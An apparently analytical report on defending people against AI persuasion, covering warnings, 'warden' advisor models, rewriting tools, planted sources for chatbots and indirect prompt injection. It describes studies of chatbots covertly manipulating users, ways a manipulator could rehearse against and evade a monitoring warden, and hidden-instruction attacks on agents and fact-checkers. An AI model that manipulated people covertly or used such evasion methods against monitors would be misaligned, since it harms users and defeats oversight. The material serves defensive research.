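| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | No. The chatbot's server never received information about which disclosure people saw |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | No. The chatbot had the same instructions in every group |
| Orchinik and Rand | Apparently not. They describe no instructions about the warning |
| Linegar and colleagues | No. Everyone assigned to a rumour read the same false article |
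| Ho and colleagues | No. The hospital sent prepared emails in a set order |
| Salvi and colleagues | Partly. One version of the chatbot hid its aim, but only from people who had no warning |

These designs sensibly kept the chatbot unchanged to isolate the warning's effect on people, so they measure protection only against a manipulator who doesn't adapt. Manipulators who adapt can do at least as well, because they can keep the old method if they find nothing better. The reductions of about half are therefore probably the most that defenders can expect from these warnings.

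Researchers could easily test an adaptive persuader by giving half of the chatbots the text of the warning and asking them to persuade people who had read it. Such a chatbot might praise the user's caution, concede a point to the other side or offer sources before being asked. Nobody in these studies tried this, so it is unknown how much of the 48% would remain.

### Hiding the intent

A rule that forces campaigns to disclose their intent would have the most effect on campaigns that obey it. Chen and colleagues estimated that chatbot persuasion costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter. If disclosure halved the effect in the field, as it did in the British experiment, the cost would double to $96 to $148. Ordinary campaigning costs about $100, so a law-abiding campaign would have little reason to use chatbots and might return to ordinary methods.

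A dishonest campaign could describe its chatbot as an information service. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that a disclosure depends on what the operator reports, and argue for making disclosures binding and open to audit. Audits can reach a registered party or a technology company, but a foreign operator working through fake accounts would ignore them, as it ignores the rules against those accounts.

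The general warning avoids this problem because a school, a browser or a public broadcaster could deliver it without the manipulator's cooperation. In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, it reduced persuasion by 3.23 points, compared with 3.50 for the version that also revealed which side the chatbot was on. Both estimates are imprecise, but they are no evidence that a manipulator would gain much by hiding the chatbot's side.

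Hiding the promotion also made it less effective. When Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to conceal that it was promoting anything, the share of people who chose a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 40.7%. Concealment did make the promoted books harder to identify, with people's accuracy falling from 17.9% to 9.5%. But the seller lost far more by hiding the promotion than by accepting the warning and the label.

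Suppose a seller earns $1 for every sponsored book sold. Out of 1,000 customers, labelled promotion would bring in $555 and hidden promotion $407. Hiding the promotion would be more profitable only if the label cost the seller more than $148 in other ways, such as fines or lost customers. This is a problem for defenders who rely on punishment, because the more the public penalises disclosed persuasion, the more a campaign gains by hiding it, unless hidden persuasion carries a larger expected penalty.

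Concealment also kept some of the persuasive text from reaching users in the basic income experiment. To keep the assistant from giving itself away, Velez and colleagues had a second model check its remarks about basic income and delete closing paragraphs that seemed forced.

Covert persuasion was more effective when people were already discussing the subject. In a side test, Velez and colleagues paid users to talk about social media with the assistant, which was secretly instructed to present it favourably. This moved users' views by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. A warning might reduce that effect, but people would have to remember it while getting what they thought was ordinary help.

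### Techniques outside the lesson

Prebunking campaigns are public, so manipulators can learn from them too. In *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) tested three videos on 19,735 people. The videos were made for what the researchers describe as the largest prebunking campaign. Anyone planning to mislead European voters could watch them, note which tricks they cover and use others.

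Persuasive chatbots may not need to change to get past prebunking videos. The YouTube study's videos covered emotional language, incoherence, false choices, scapegoating and personal attacks. The most effective chatbots in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments relied on large numbers of facts, a technique that none of those videos teaches people to question. A chatbot can stay calm, coherent and polite while selecting true facts that support only one side. Someone who had learned to spot the five techniques might even take the absence of emotional language as a sign of honesty.

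Orchinik and Rand's warning mentions one-sided information, which may be why it worked against a chatbot that argued with facts. Linegar and colleagues found that the lesson also protected people against rumours it didn't cover, which is encouraging, but those rumours were about elections too. Neither result shows what happens when a manipulator studies the training and deliberately picks something it leaves out. The phishing emails offer a hint, since trained employees were far less likely than untrained ones to fall for a warning about their login (about 1.1% against 3.4%) but hardly less likely to fall for an email about the vacation policy.

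### Habituation and general distrust

Warnings may also become less effective as people see them more often. Participants in these experiments saw an unfamiliar warning before or during a single conversation. If chatbots displayed it in every conversation, and one conversation in 1,000 were manipulative, 999 of every 1,000 warnings would be false positives, and users would be sensible to ignore them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that their disclosure could also weaken with repetition, in which case manipulators could wait until it no longer worked.

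The warning would stay informative if it appeared only when there was some sign of manipulation, but an advisor agent would have to watch for those signs. Disclosure of intent is more selective than a general warning because it appears only when a campaign admits it is trying to persuade people.

If people do keep paying attention, the warning may make them resist good advice as well as bad. Chatbots can also use persuasion to correct a conspiracy theory or explain why a vaccine is safe. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in trust in AI, but trust is a poor measure of whether people can tell good advice from bad. They call for research on how the warning affects beneficial persuasion. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite an experiment in which a general warning about misleading information on social media lowered belief in both true and false headlines.

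Some manipulators would welcome that result. A campaign that wants voters to doubt a genuine election result, or a government that wants its citizens to believe no news at all, gains when people become harder to convince of anything, although a fraudster or a candidate spreading a false story loses. The reader in the earlier example went from believing 69% of true headlines to believing 50%. A propagandist who aimed to spread general distrust would want that change, and in this case the defenders would have caused it.

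## AI advisors that watch for manipulation

An advisor agent, or warden, avoids constant warnings by staying silent until a conversation starts to look manipulative. But manipulation is difficult to tell from honest advice, and a mistaken warning may lead users to turn down help they need.

Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested a simple warden, an off-the-shelf language model with a page of instructions. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

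1. The other AI sends the user a message.
2. The warden reads the conversation so far, but can't see the other AI's private reasoning.
3. The warden either stays silent or sends the user a private note, with a risk level (medium or high) and two or three sentences of advice, including one concrete action.
4. The user replies to the other AI, and is free to ignore the note.

The warden can't block or change messages. Its instructions list the signs that justify a note, such as false urgency, false claims of authority, appeals to guilt, growing pressure after the user resists, or a user who seems to be giving in. It should stay silent when a request is routine, when the user is already coping, or when it has only a vague suspicion.

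### Four decisions with and without a warden

Wachowiak and colleagues recruited 120 people, who each made four decisions with an AI's help. The AI had a hidden goal in two of the decisions, chosen at random, and helped honestly in the other two. Some participants had a warden for all four decisions and the rest had none. The manipulative AI ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the warden on an older, weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

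Without a warden, the manipulative AI got the decision it wanted 65.4% of the time. With one, it succeeded 30.4% of the time.

| Decision | What the manipulative AI wanted | Fall in its success with a warden |
|---|---|---|
| Which fund to invest in | A worse fund that paid the broker a high fee | 45 points |
| Which files to share with a coding assistant | Access to the user's whole home folder | 39 points |
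| Which plan to pitch to a company's board | The bolder plan, which was likely to pay less | 38 points |
| Whom to hire | The weaker candidate | 19 points (not significant) |

Giving the manipulative AI the user's answers to a personality questionnaire did not significantly improve its success. The estimated change ranged from a 19-point fall to a 20-point rise, depending on the decision, so the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect.

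A warden this good would deter a manipulator only if it pushed the success rate below the manipulator's break-even rate. Suppose a crooked broker earns $20 from each success and spends $5 to start each conversation. The broker breaks even at a 25% success rate, so a warden that cuts success to 30.4% protects many customers but leaves the business profitable. If each conversation cost $8, the break-even rate would be 40% and the broker would quit.

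### Weak wardens and strong manipulators

To compare different wardens, Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which an AI played the user. These covered 14 decisions, including whether to release classified files and whether to let an AI out of a secure test environment. The manipulative AI succeeded in 34.7% of cases without a warden and 12.3% with one. The simulated users followed the warden's advice much more closely than people did, so these results are more useful for comparing wardens than for predicting how well one would protect people.

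The manipulator in these comparisons was always the strongest of three models from the same company. A warden as strong as the manipulator cut the manipulator's success rate to 10.8%, and a warden no stronger than the simulated user cut it to 13.5%. The weak warden gave about nine-tenths of the protection of the strong one. A small model running on a phone might be able to protect the phone's owner from a much more capable manipulator.

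Part of the protection may come from making users more cautious. Telling simulated users to look out for manipulation, without giving them a warden, worked better than some wardens but worse than several others. Manipulators succeeded 23 points less often when the warden could explain its concern in its notes than when it could only announce a risk. Nobody has repeated that comparison with people.

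### Recognising subtle manipulation

Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, made their advisor a cartoon dog that sits beside the chat and barks when it detects a trick. They tested it on 150 people who used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. At ten fixed points in the 28 turns, the chatbot flattered the user, favoured a brand, pretended to have human memories, slipped in an unrelated topic or encouraged something harmful.

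People without any help followed the chatbot's steering 71.7% of the time, while those who saw a warning they could dismiss with a click followed it 53.7% of the time. For example, half of the people without help chose a hotel that cost more and had worse reviews than the alternative, compared with 13% of those who saw the warnings.

A stricter version of the dog made people reply to each warning before they could continue. They followed the steering 63.0% of the time, which was not significantly different from the rate in either of those groups. Two other groups learned about the tricks beforehand and followed the steering about 60% of the time. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment can't show that live warnings work better than lessons.

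The dismissable warnings seem to have changed people's choices without making them more aware of manipulation. Users could flag any message they found suspicious, but 80% never flagged any of the scripted tricks, and those who had seen warnings flagged no more than the rest. A company that surveyed its users about manipulation might therefore conclude that a useful warden had no effect.

The dog's software agreed with the script on about 80% of turns. In the two groups that saw its warnings, it raised about four false alarms per person and missed about one of the ten tricks. But these tricks were fairly obvious. For instance, the chatbot might claim to remember the smell of fresh bread. Two human judges usually agreed on which messages contained a trick.

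*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* found that subtler manipulation is much harder to detect. Its manipulative chatbot could use 17 tactics. An early version used them so openly that people noticed without help, so the researchers toned it down. Two of the researchers then labelled 100 of its replies and agreed only moderately, scoring 0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI classifier barely agreed with them, scoring 0.01 to 0.11.

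The researchers gave up on detecting manipulation from text and let their tool read the manipulative chatbot's plan, where the chatbot noted its next tactic. Among 488 people, those without the tool moved 15.3 points on a 100-point scale towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, and those with it moved 3.3 points. This shows how much explanations can help when detection is nearly perfect, but no real manipulator would hand over its plans.

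Tarsney has proposed laws that would give advisors some of that information. The laws would require all AI-generated content to carry a record of the model that produced it, the prompt and the unedited output. An advisor could then check whether someone had told the AI to mislead. A company or political party might comply, but a fraudster would not, and if the fraudster used an open model, no company would have records to check.

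### Rewriting manipulative text

A tool could also remove the manipulation before the user reads it. *Proactive Defense* (Volkova, Dupree and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one AI looks for 23 persuasion techniques in a text and another rewrites the text to correct them while keeping all the information. *Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021) suggests a browser extension that would keep a speaker's ideas in a video but remove the charisma or substitute a less attractive actor.

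A tool can only rewrite the manipulation it detects. Volkova and colleagues gave several models a score that combines how many manipulation techniques they found with how often their detections were correct, where 1 is perfect. The models reliably recognised appeals to authority and fear. But several scored below 0.2 on red herrings and on attacks on someone's reputation, so a tool using them would often leave these in place.

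It is also unclear whether the rewritten texts would protect anyone. Volkova and colleagues used software to rate the texts' emotion and moral language, but did not test them on readers. Their design includes an AI that produces manipulative text, but they used an existing collection of examples instead, so the experiments did not test the defence against text written to get past it.

Like the prebunking videos, a rewriting tool would probably do little against chatbots that persuade with large numbers of facts, since it is supposed to preserve facts. Rewriting can also remove emotion that belongs in the text, such as the distress in an honest appeal for famine relief. If the tool doesn't show what it changed, the reader won't learn that the sender tried to manipulate them, so the sender's reputation won't suffer.

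### When most conversations are honest

Wachowiak and colleagues also found that when the other AI was honest, people with a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often than people without one. The warden sometimes mistook an honest discussion of two job candidates for steering. When an honest adviser recommended the fund with the best average return, the warden could treat the adviser's persistence as pressure, which reinforced some users' fear of the worst case.

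Some false alarms did no harm. In the file-sharing decision, users often offered the assistant a single file instead of a whole folder, which still let it do its job. In the board decision, people with an honest AI chose better when they had a warden. The average loss of 8.6 points is imprecise because it comes from only about 240 decisions. In the simulations, the loss was 14.8 points.

These losses matter more outside the laboratory, where probably far fewer than half of conversations are manipulative. The table applies the results from the human experiment to 1,000 conversations.

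| Share of conversations that are manipulative | Manipulations the warden stops | Good decisions it costs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 175 | 43 |
| 20% | 70 | 69 |
| 5% | 18 | 82 |
| 1% | 3.5 | 85 |

If a successful manipulation and a lost good decision are equally harmful, the warden is worth having only when at least a fifth of conversations are manipulative. With the figures from the simulations, the threshold is two-fifths.

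The two kinds of harm are rarely equal, however. If 1% of conversations are manipulative, the warden still does more good than harm if a successful manipulation is at least 24 times as harmful as a lost good decision. Suppose a fraud costs its victim $5,000 and turning down good advice costs $100. Over 1,000 conversations, the warden would save people $17,500 in frauds and cost them $8,500 in missed opportunities. The same warden would do more harm than good against a chatbot that only steers people to a slightly worse hotel.

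The makers of a warden could therefore switch it on only in risky situations, such as when a stranger brings up an investment. They could also try to reduce false alarms. If 1% of conversations were manipulative, and losing a good decision did as much harm as being manipulated, the loss of good decisions would have to fall from 8.6 points to about 0.35 for the warden to prevent as much harm as it causes.

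The other two experiments can't confirm the size of this loss. Poonsiriwong and colleagues measured how often people followed steered advice, which doesn't show whether the false alarms led them to reject honest suggestions. Everyone in the DISARM experiment talked to a manipulative chatbot, so a tool that made people distrust every AI would have looked just as successful.

### What the manipulator knew

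The appendix to *LLM Wardens* contains the manipulative AI's general instructions, which were to persuade the other party, keep its messages short and natural, and use any material it had about them. These instructions don't mention a warden. In the simulations, the researchers also told the AI playing the user never to reveal the warden's advice, which made it harder for the manipulator to find out about the warden.

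The manipulators in the other experiments were just as unprepared for the protective tools. Poonsiriwong and colleagues fixed the timing and type of each tactic in advance. The chatbot in the DISARM experiment backed off when a user resisted and dropped any tactic it had used three times, but it followed these rules whether or not the user had the tool.

As with the one-off warnings, the 30.4% success rate is therefore a minimum for a manipulator who adapts well. Such a manipulator's actual rate could be anywhere from 30.4% to the original 65.4%, or higher if they found a method better than the original. To settle whether wardens start an arms race, researchers would need to know that rate and how much effort it takes to search for a better method.

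The search might be cheap. The simulations cost Wachowiak and colleagues $1,050 in model fees, about 6.5 cents per conversation, and anyone can download their test program and the warden's instructions. Suppose a manipulator holds 10,000 conversations and earns $20 from each success. At the rates in the human experiment, the warden would reduce the manipulator's revenue by $70,000, while rehearsing 10,000 conversations against a copy of the warden would cost about $650. Tactics that work on a simulated user may fail with a person, but the manipulator could afford many failures.

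The warden gave the least protection in the hiring decision, perhaps because someone can promote the weaker candidate while appearing to weigh up both calmly. The warden is instructed to look mainly for pressure and false claims. A broker who knew this might evade it by dropping the urgency, mentioning real advantages of the worse fund and never pushing after a refusal. If that cut the warden's benefit from 35 points to 19, as in the hiring decision, while honest advisers lost as much as before, the warden would do more good than harm only if more than 31% of conversations were manipulative.

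A manipulator might also try to deceive the warden itself or turn the user against it.

### Training attackers and defenders together

Researchers have tested adaptive attackers in a related field, protecting AI agents from hidden instructions. An agent that reads someone's email, for example, may come across a message telling it to forward the owner's passwords. Over repeated rounds, *CoDeL* (2026) trained an attacker to write such instructions and a defender to resist them. It also froze each side in turn to see what difference adaptation made.

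| Who adapted | Attack success at the start | Attack success at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Defender only | 40.4% | 0% |
| Both | 29.4% | 3.2% |
| Attacker only | 27.3% | 66.2% |

After three rounds, a fixed set of attacks succeeded against the defender only 4.5% of the time. But an attacker that kept adapting against a fixed defender more than doubled its success. A company that released a warden and then left it unchanged would be in the same position as that fixed defender.

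The defender did well when both sides adapted, which is encouraging for anyone who can keep a warden up to date. But the training gave the defender new examples of the attacker's best attacks in every round. Real manipulators keep their methods secret, so the maker of a warden would have to learn about them from users' reports, as webmail companies do with spam. Some victims never realise they were manipulated and would not report it. The targets in *CoDeL* were also AI systems, which developers can retrain much more easily than people can change their habits.

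If a defender sees only attacks in this kind of training, it can also learn to win by refusing everything. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) avoids this by having the attacker also rewrite harmless requests so that they look suspicious but remain harmless. The defender then has to learn to tell them apart from real attacks. A warden would need similar practice with honest people who sound pushy, such as a doctor urging a patient to go to hospital tonight.

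Wachowiak and colleagues plan to improve their warden's instructions or train a model for the job. To test for an arms race, researchers would need to let the manipulator improve at the same time and then measure both sides' success with real people. They would also need to include honest advisers in every round, to show whether the warden was getting better at recognising manipulation or just becoming more suspicious.

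### Will better AI favour manipulators or advisors?

AI improves the tools for both manipulating people and protecting them, and writers disagree about which will gain more. Barnes worries that it is easier to train AI to persuade than to explain things honestly. A developer can train a persuasive AI just by asking people whether they changed their minds, and at $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations. Training an AI to explain things correctly is slower and more expensive because experts have to check the explanations.

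Barnes also thinks there may be a point of no return. Once very persuasive systems are common, whoever controls them could talk people out of adopting honest tools or into trusting dishonest ones. But she adds that people who already rely on truthful assistants by then would have protection. On this view, an imperfect warden today could be worth more than a better one in ten years.

However, a warden only has to notice when someone is steering the user, which may be easier to train than explaining everything correctly. Lukas Finnveden, in Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), points to a proposal by Tom Davidson for training AI to recognise arguments that persuade people equally well whether the conclusion is true or false. Developers could use questions with known answers, so they would not need an expert to judge each argument. That would reduce the manipulators' training advantage. But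 an AI trained this way might do worse on questions of politics or ethics, where nobody can supply an answer key.

Barnes gives another reason to doubt that persuasion will get out of control. Humans evolved among others who wanted to manipulate them, so there are probably few easy ways for a stranger they don't trust to change their important beliefs in a short conversation. She expects more danger from AI companions and assistants that people talk to for months and come to trust. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of covert argument from an assistant had little effect, but they did not test a companion that users had grown attached to.

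Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on *Risks from AI persuasion*, argues that manipulators don't need a superhumanly persuasive chatbot. He describes a world without one, where AI makes censorship a hundred times cheaper and propaganda twice as effective. Ideologies with these tools gradually spread at the expense of those without them. Defenders could stop most individual attempts at manipulation and still lose ground over the years.

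Kokotajlo set this scenario in 2026, and the evidence for a doubling is weak so far. The Russia-linked website, for example, did not become clearly more persuasive after it switched to AI. But his point about censorship is harder to answer. A warden that judges messages can't warn people about those a censor has removed. An advisor that searches for missing information could help, but only if the censor hasn't also cut off its sources.

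Tarsney is more optimistic about defence. He argues that it is easier to lead people towards what they would believe after careful thought than away from it. An honest advisor can present the relevant information and let people think, while a deceiver has to work against their judgement, hope that they don't come across certain facts, and keep the lies consistent. Tarsney notes that most scams fool only a tiny fraction of their targets, and that people make far more money by selling genuine goods than by fraud. He concludes that a defensive system without goals of its own could protect people even from a more powerful AI pursuing its own goals.

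Weak wardens succeeded in the simulations, which supports Tarsney's argument, although the manipulators didn't know about the wardens. Finnveden cites further evidence in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), from a test in which AI models were significantly better at persuading people of true things than of false ones.

But a manipulator can mislead people by selecting true facts, which leaves no lies to keep consistent and requires the advisor to notice what is missing. Hackenburg and colleagues found that more persuasive chatbots tended to be less accurate, so the advantage of truth doesn't stop false claims from becoming more common as persuasion improves. Tarsney accepts that the advantage is not absolute, since a dangerous AI might need to deceive people only once or twice to achieve its goal.

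Tarsney suggests giving the defender further advantages. It could get full information about the AI it monitors, while that AI gets as little as possible about the defender. The defender could also run thousands of staged tests to see whether the other AI tries to deceive someone who seems naive, erasing that AI's memory after each test. These measures suit a company that monitors its own AI. A member of the public with a warden on their phone doesn't control a fraudster's chatbot in this way, and the fraudster can get a copy of the warden to practise on.

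*AI for AI for Epistemics*, by the research organisation Forethought, predicts that the shortage of good tools will matter less over time, because as AI takes over more research and programming, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build a strong advisor quickly. That would help defenders update their advisors before manipulators had recovered the cost of developing a new method. But manipulators can buy computing power too, so faster research alone doesn't favour either side.

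Defenders would then lack users. People have to install an advisor and trust it before it can help them, while a manipulator can send a message without permission. Better technology won't remove this advantage. Phone and browser makers could reduce it by including an advisor as standard, and Tarsney suggests that laws or industry agreements could require AI companies to attach a defensive system's comments to everything their models produce.

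Getting people to adopt a tool quickly risks what Forethought calls trust lock-in. A mediocre advisor that arrives early may win so many users that better ones can't replace it, especially if it recommends itself and disparages its rivals. Forethought proposes supporting tools that outsiders can inspect, so that people can settle disputes about which ones deserve trust. But this would also let manipulators learn how each tool works.

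Finnveden worries that a trusted advisor might protect people too well. In the future he describes, people will need AI assistants to filter out manipulation by other AIs. Some will ask their assistants to shield them from any argument for views they find repugnant. A few of those views may be correct, and these people would never find out. Religious or political communities could also press their members to use such filters. If all the members of a group used them, the group would be protected from outside manipulators, but outsiders would also be unable to correct its mistakes.

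A warden that only advises is less likely to cause this than a filter, because the user still sees the other side's message. Tarsney's defensive systems also leave the message in place, an approach he calls minimal paternalism. By his definition of manipulation, an advisor that hid a good argument would itself be manipulating its user.

Even advice that people can ignore may strengthen the views they already hold. In the investment decision, some users already worried about the worst case, and the warden's notes made them worry more when an honest adviser was recommending the better fund. A warden that adapted to its user's preferences might reinforce existing views more often, since people tend to like being told that they were right to be suspicious. Its makers could check for this by measuring how often users change their minds after a good argument, as well as how often they resist a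 bad one.

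## Attacks on the defence tools themselves

A warden reads every message the other side sends, so a manipulator can aim some of them at the warden instead of the user. Fact-checkers have a similar weakness because they have to read the claim and whatever evidence they find. Many people now ask the same general assistant what happened and whether a claim is true.

Such an assistant is an attractive target because it gives a manipulator access to its users. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the covert chatbot struggled partly because its users seldom raised the subject. Someone who asks an assistant whether a candidate took bribes has already raised the subject and wants an answer. Suppose 200,000 people ask that question, and a planted story makes the assistant answer wrongly a quarter of the time. The manipulator then misinforms 50,000 interested people by deceiving one program.

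A manipulator can plant sources for the assistant to find, or write text that influences the AI itself. The company that owns the assistant needs neither method, because it can change the assistant's instructions.

### Planting sources for chatbots to find

Chatbots learn from text collected in advance, mostly from the web, and many also search the web while answering. Planted pages can reach users either way, but search is faster. The BBC reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his own website calling himself a champion hot-dog eater. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were repeating the claim by the next day, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*.

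The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that VIGINUM exposed in February 2024, is the best-known suspected attempt to do this on a large scale. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) cites investigations that found the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to get into AI training data rather than to attract human readers. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers.

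A test the following month found far fewer false answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, four chatbots gave 416 answers to 13 questions about Kremlin claims. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% linked to the network's sites, mostly with a warning. The study criticises NewsGuard for relying on obscure questions and for mixing up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. Nearly all the links appeared in answers to very specific questions on subjects that reputable outlets had not covered, a gap researchers call a data void. The study concludes that data voids explain the false answers better than deliberate manipulation of chatbots does.

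But a manipulator can create a data void by inventing an event, since no reputable outlet will have reported something that never happened. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested two models on claims of this kind, such as Russia's supposed capture of a Ukrainian village called Volnoye. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated the contested claims in about 70% of their answers. Many answers included a caveat, but Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of its answers and Mistral in about 34%.

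Chatbots do better with stories that someone has already debunked. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), six chatbots answered 30 questions about 15 false stories that NewsGuard had fact-checked. They debunked the story in roughly three-quarters of their answers and left it unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both.

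| Audit | Subjects | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Claims from the Pravda network | 33% of answers repeated the claim |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | Widely debunked and obscure claims | 5% supported the claim |
| NPR, July 2026 | Stories with a fact-check | About 25% did not clearly debunk the story |
| GDI, 2026 | Stories with little or no mainstream coverage | About 70% repeated the claim, with or without a caveat |

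The audits tested different models and counted failures differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Still, the choice of subject probably explains much of the gap between the last two. But few people ask about Volnoye. To mislead many users, a manipulator needs a popular story that nobody has debunked yet, such as a scandal in its first few hours.

### The Talarico video

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of misconduct. It was probably AI-generated, and researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian campaign known for inventing scandals. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it.

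The next morning, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI Overview were repeating the accusation, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the matter. Google and Microsoft had announced safeguards for the midterm elections a month earlier.

According to the article, Storm-1516 may not have been targeting chatbots. A video that spreads widely on X leaves traces across the web, and chatbots may simply have picked them up. Nobody has reported how many users saw or believed the false answers.

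Chatbots could not reliably have exposed the fake by examining the video, either. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests of chatbots by the Brennan Center. The chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even ones they had made themselves.

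### The Hanover Institute

A manipulator with more time can build a source that looks authoritative. The Hanover Institute for Public Policy presented itself as an American think tank, but it had no named staff, no address and apparently no legal existence. Piro, a New York media company, created its website for the Israeli government. The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026) counted 124 reports, totalling over 560,000 words, that the institute published between 6 and 14 August 2026. All but one of the headlines opened with a question like those people type into chatbots. Piro advertises "content engineered for how LLMs evaluate credibility" on its website.

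A fact-checker might have found little to correct in the reports, which cited the World Bank, United Nations agencies and Amnesty International. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) points out that some of them even contradicted the Israeli government. Much of the slant came from selection and repetition. One study of antisemitic comments on Facebook appeared 454 times across 88 reports, including a report on land registration.

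Piro's co-founder said the firm's job was to publish accurate, sourced facts and counter misinformation. Tarsney's definition of manipulation does not require a statement to be false, so the site could still be manipulative even if every fact on it were accurate. Each page disclosed the Israeli connection in its footer, but people who read only a chatbot's summary would see the disclosure only if the chatbot included it.

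Press coverage of the site began on 14 August, and the site had published nothing more when The Guardian's article appeared on 26 August. When the newspaper asked ChatGPT about the institute's research, the answer linked to four of the institute's reports but warned of controversy over who was paying for them. By then, ChatGPT could draw on the press coverage as well as the planted reports.

The institute was part of a larger Israeli campaign. A team working with Brad Parscale, a former manager of Donald Trump's election campaign, built nine websites for AI platforms to draw on. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) reports that the team first tested the content on a simulated AI platform. A fraudster might test messages on a copy of a warden in the same way. Seven of the sites run by Parscale's firm appeared 294 times in the July index of Common Crawl, a web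 archive that supplies training data to AI developers. Developers filter that data, so a page in the archive will not necessarily influence a model. If it does, users may get the page's claims with no source to check.

Israeli officials told the press in July that the government had paid a lot of money and that "the situation only got worse", yet the Hanover Institute began publishing the following month. Nick Cleveland-Stout, a researcher who investigated the institute, thinks the campaign is influencing chatbots but not changing American public opinion, which would mean that a sponsor can get its message into a defence tool and still fail with the public.

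### Keeping planted claims out

AI companies can rank reliable sources higher and exclude known propaganda sites, but excluding sites may not be enough. GDI compared 34 matched pairs of Claude's answers, with and without a list of 191 sites to ignore. Listed sites appeared in the search results for 30 of the answers without the list and for only one with it. But a similar number of answers agreed with the claim, 10 in one set and 13 in the other. The sample is small, and a likely reason for the similar numbers is that other sites had repeated the same claims.

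Developers can also remove such sites before training. *TildeOpen LLM* describes a model whose developers left out the Pravda network and other sites under European Union sanctions. Such a blocklist has the same weakness as the early spam blocklists, because a manipulator can register a new site that is not yet listed.

Publishing a correction helps by giving chatbots accurate information where there was none. Since February 2026, the British charity Full Fact has questioned several chatbots just before publishing its fact-checks and again afterwards. It found 39 major errors in five months. For instance, Grok, ChatGPT and one version of Gemini accepted a fake photograph of a damaged window on a Ryanair plane as real, but all three corrected themselves after the fact-check appeared. Other errors persisted, and two Gemini models kept describing a fake image of the Earth as real.

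Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and said its website answered the same questions correctly in a retest. That could mean newer models are better, but Google ran the retest after the fact-checks were available, so it can't show what Gemini would have answered in the hours before them.

In those hours, a chatbot can at least tell users how weak its evidence is. In one answer about Volnoye, Claude noted that every report it had found came from Russian state media and that it could not find independent confirmation.

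### Hidden instructions

Hidden instructions, like those in the *CoDeL* experiment, work because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it is processing as text, and can follow commands hidden in that material. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection. A manipulator could use it to make a warden treat a fraudulent conversation as harmless.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition to see how often this works. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 situations, such as an assistant sorting its user's email. An attack usually counted as a success only if it made the AI do something harmful and kept any sign of it out of the AI's final reply. Participants succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate was 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 and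 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound for single-message attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation before writing their message, which real attackers usually can't do. But an attacker who can practise on a copy of the tool does not need a high success rate. At a rate of 0.5%, 500 attempts would have a 92% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent. The attacker could then use the successful message on real people. The competition's $40,000 prize fund works out at less than $5 per successful attack.

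The models date from 2025, and newer ones may resist better. Training can also help, as it did in *CoDeL* when the defender kept adapting. However, Dziemian and colleagues point out that adaptive attackers have easily beaten defences once reported to have stopped every attack. The researchers plan to repeat the competition with new situations and models.

Another precaution is to limit what a deceived tool can do. The warden that Wachowiak and colleagues tested could only send private notes, so an attacker who took control of it could silence it or make it give bad advice, but could not make it transfer the user's money. They did not test attacks on the warden, so how much of its protection would remain under attack is unknown.

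### Arguments aimed at the AI

Ordinary persuasion also works on some AI tools, including fact-checkers. In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword claims using 15 persuasion techniques, then gave the claims to automated fact-checkers together with the correct evidence. A technique chosen at random cut accuracy by up to 17.9 percentage points. When the attacker could try every version and submit the most misleading one, accuracy on one set of claims fell to between 12.7% and 16.4%, far worse than guessing.

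That collapse probably overstates the danger. Leite and colleagues kept techniques that preserved the verdict on over 80% of sampled claims, so some of the reworded claims may have become too vague to judge. An attacker who picks whichever of 15 versions the fact-checker handles worst will pick many of those. The fact-checkers were also small models. Even so, the most damaging techniques removed concrete details, and politicians may likewise switch from checkable to vague claims when fact-checkers are watching.

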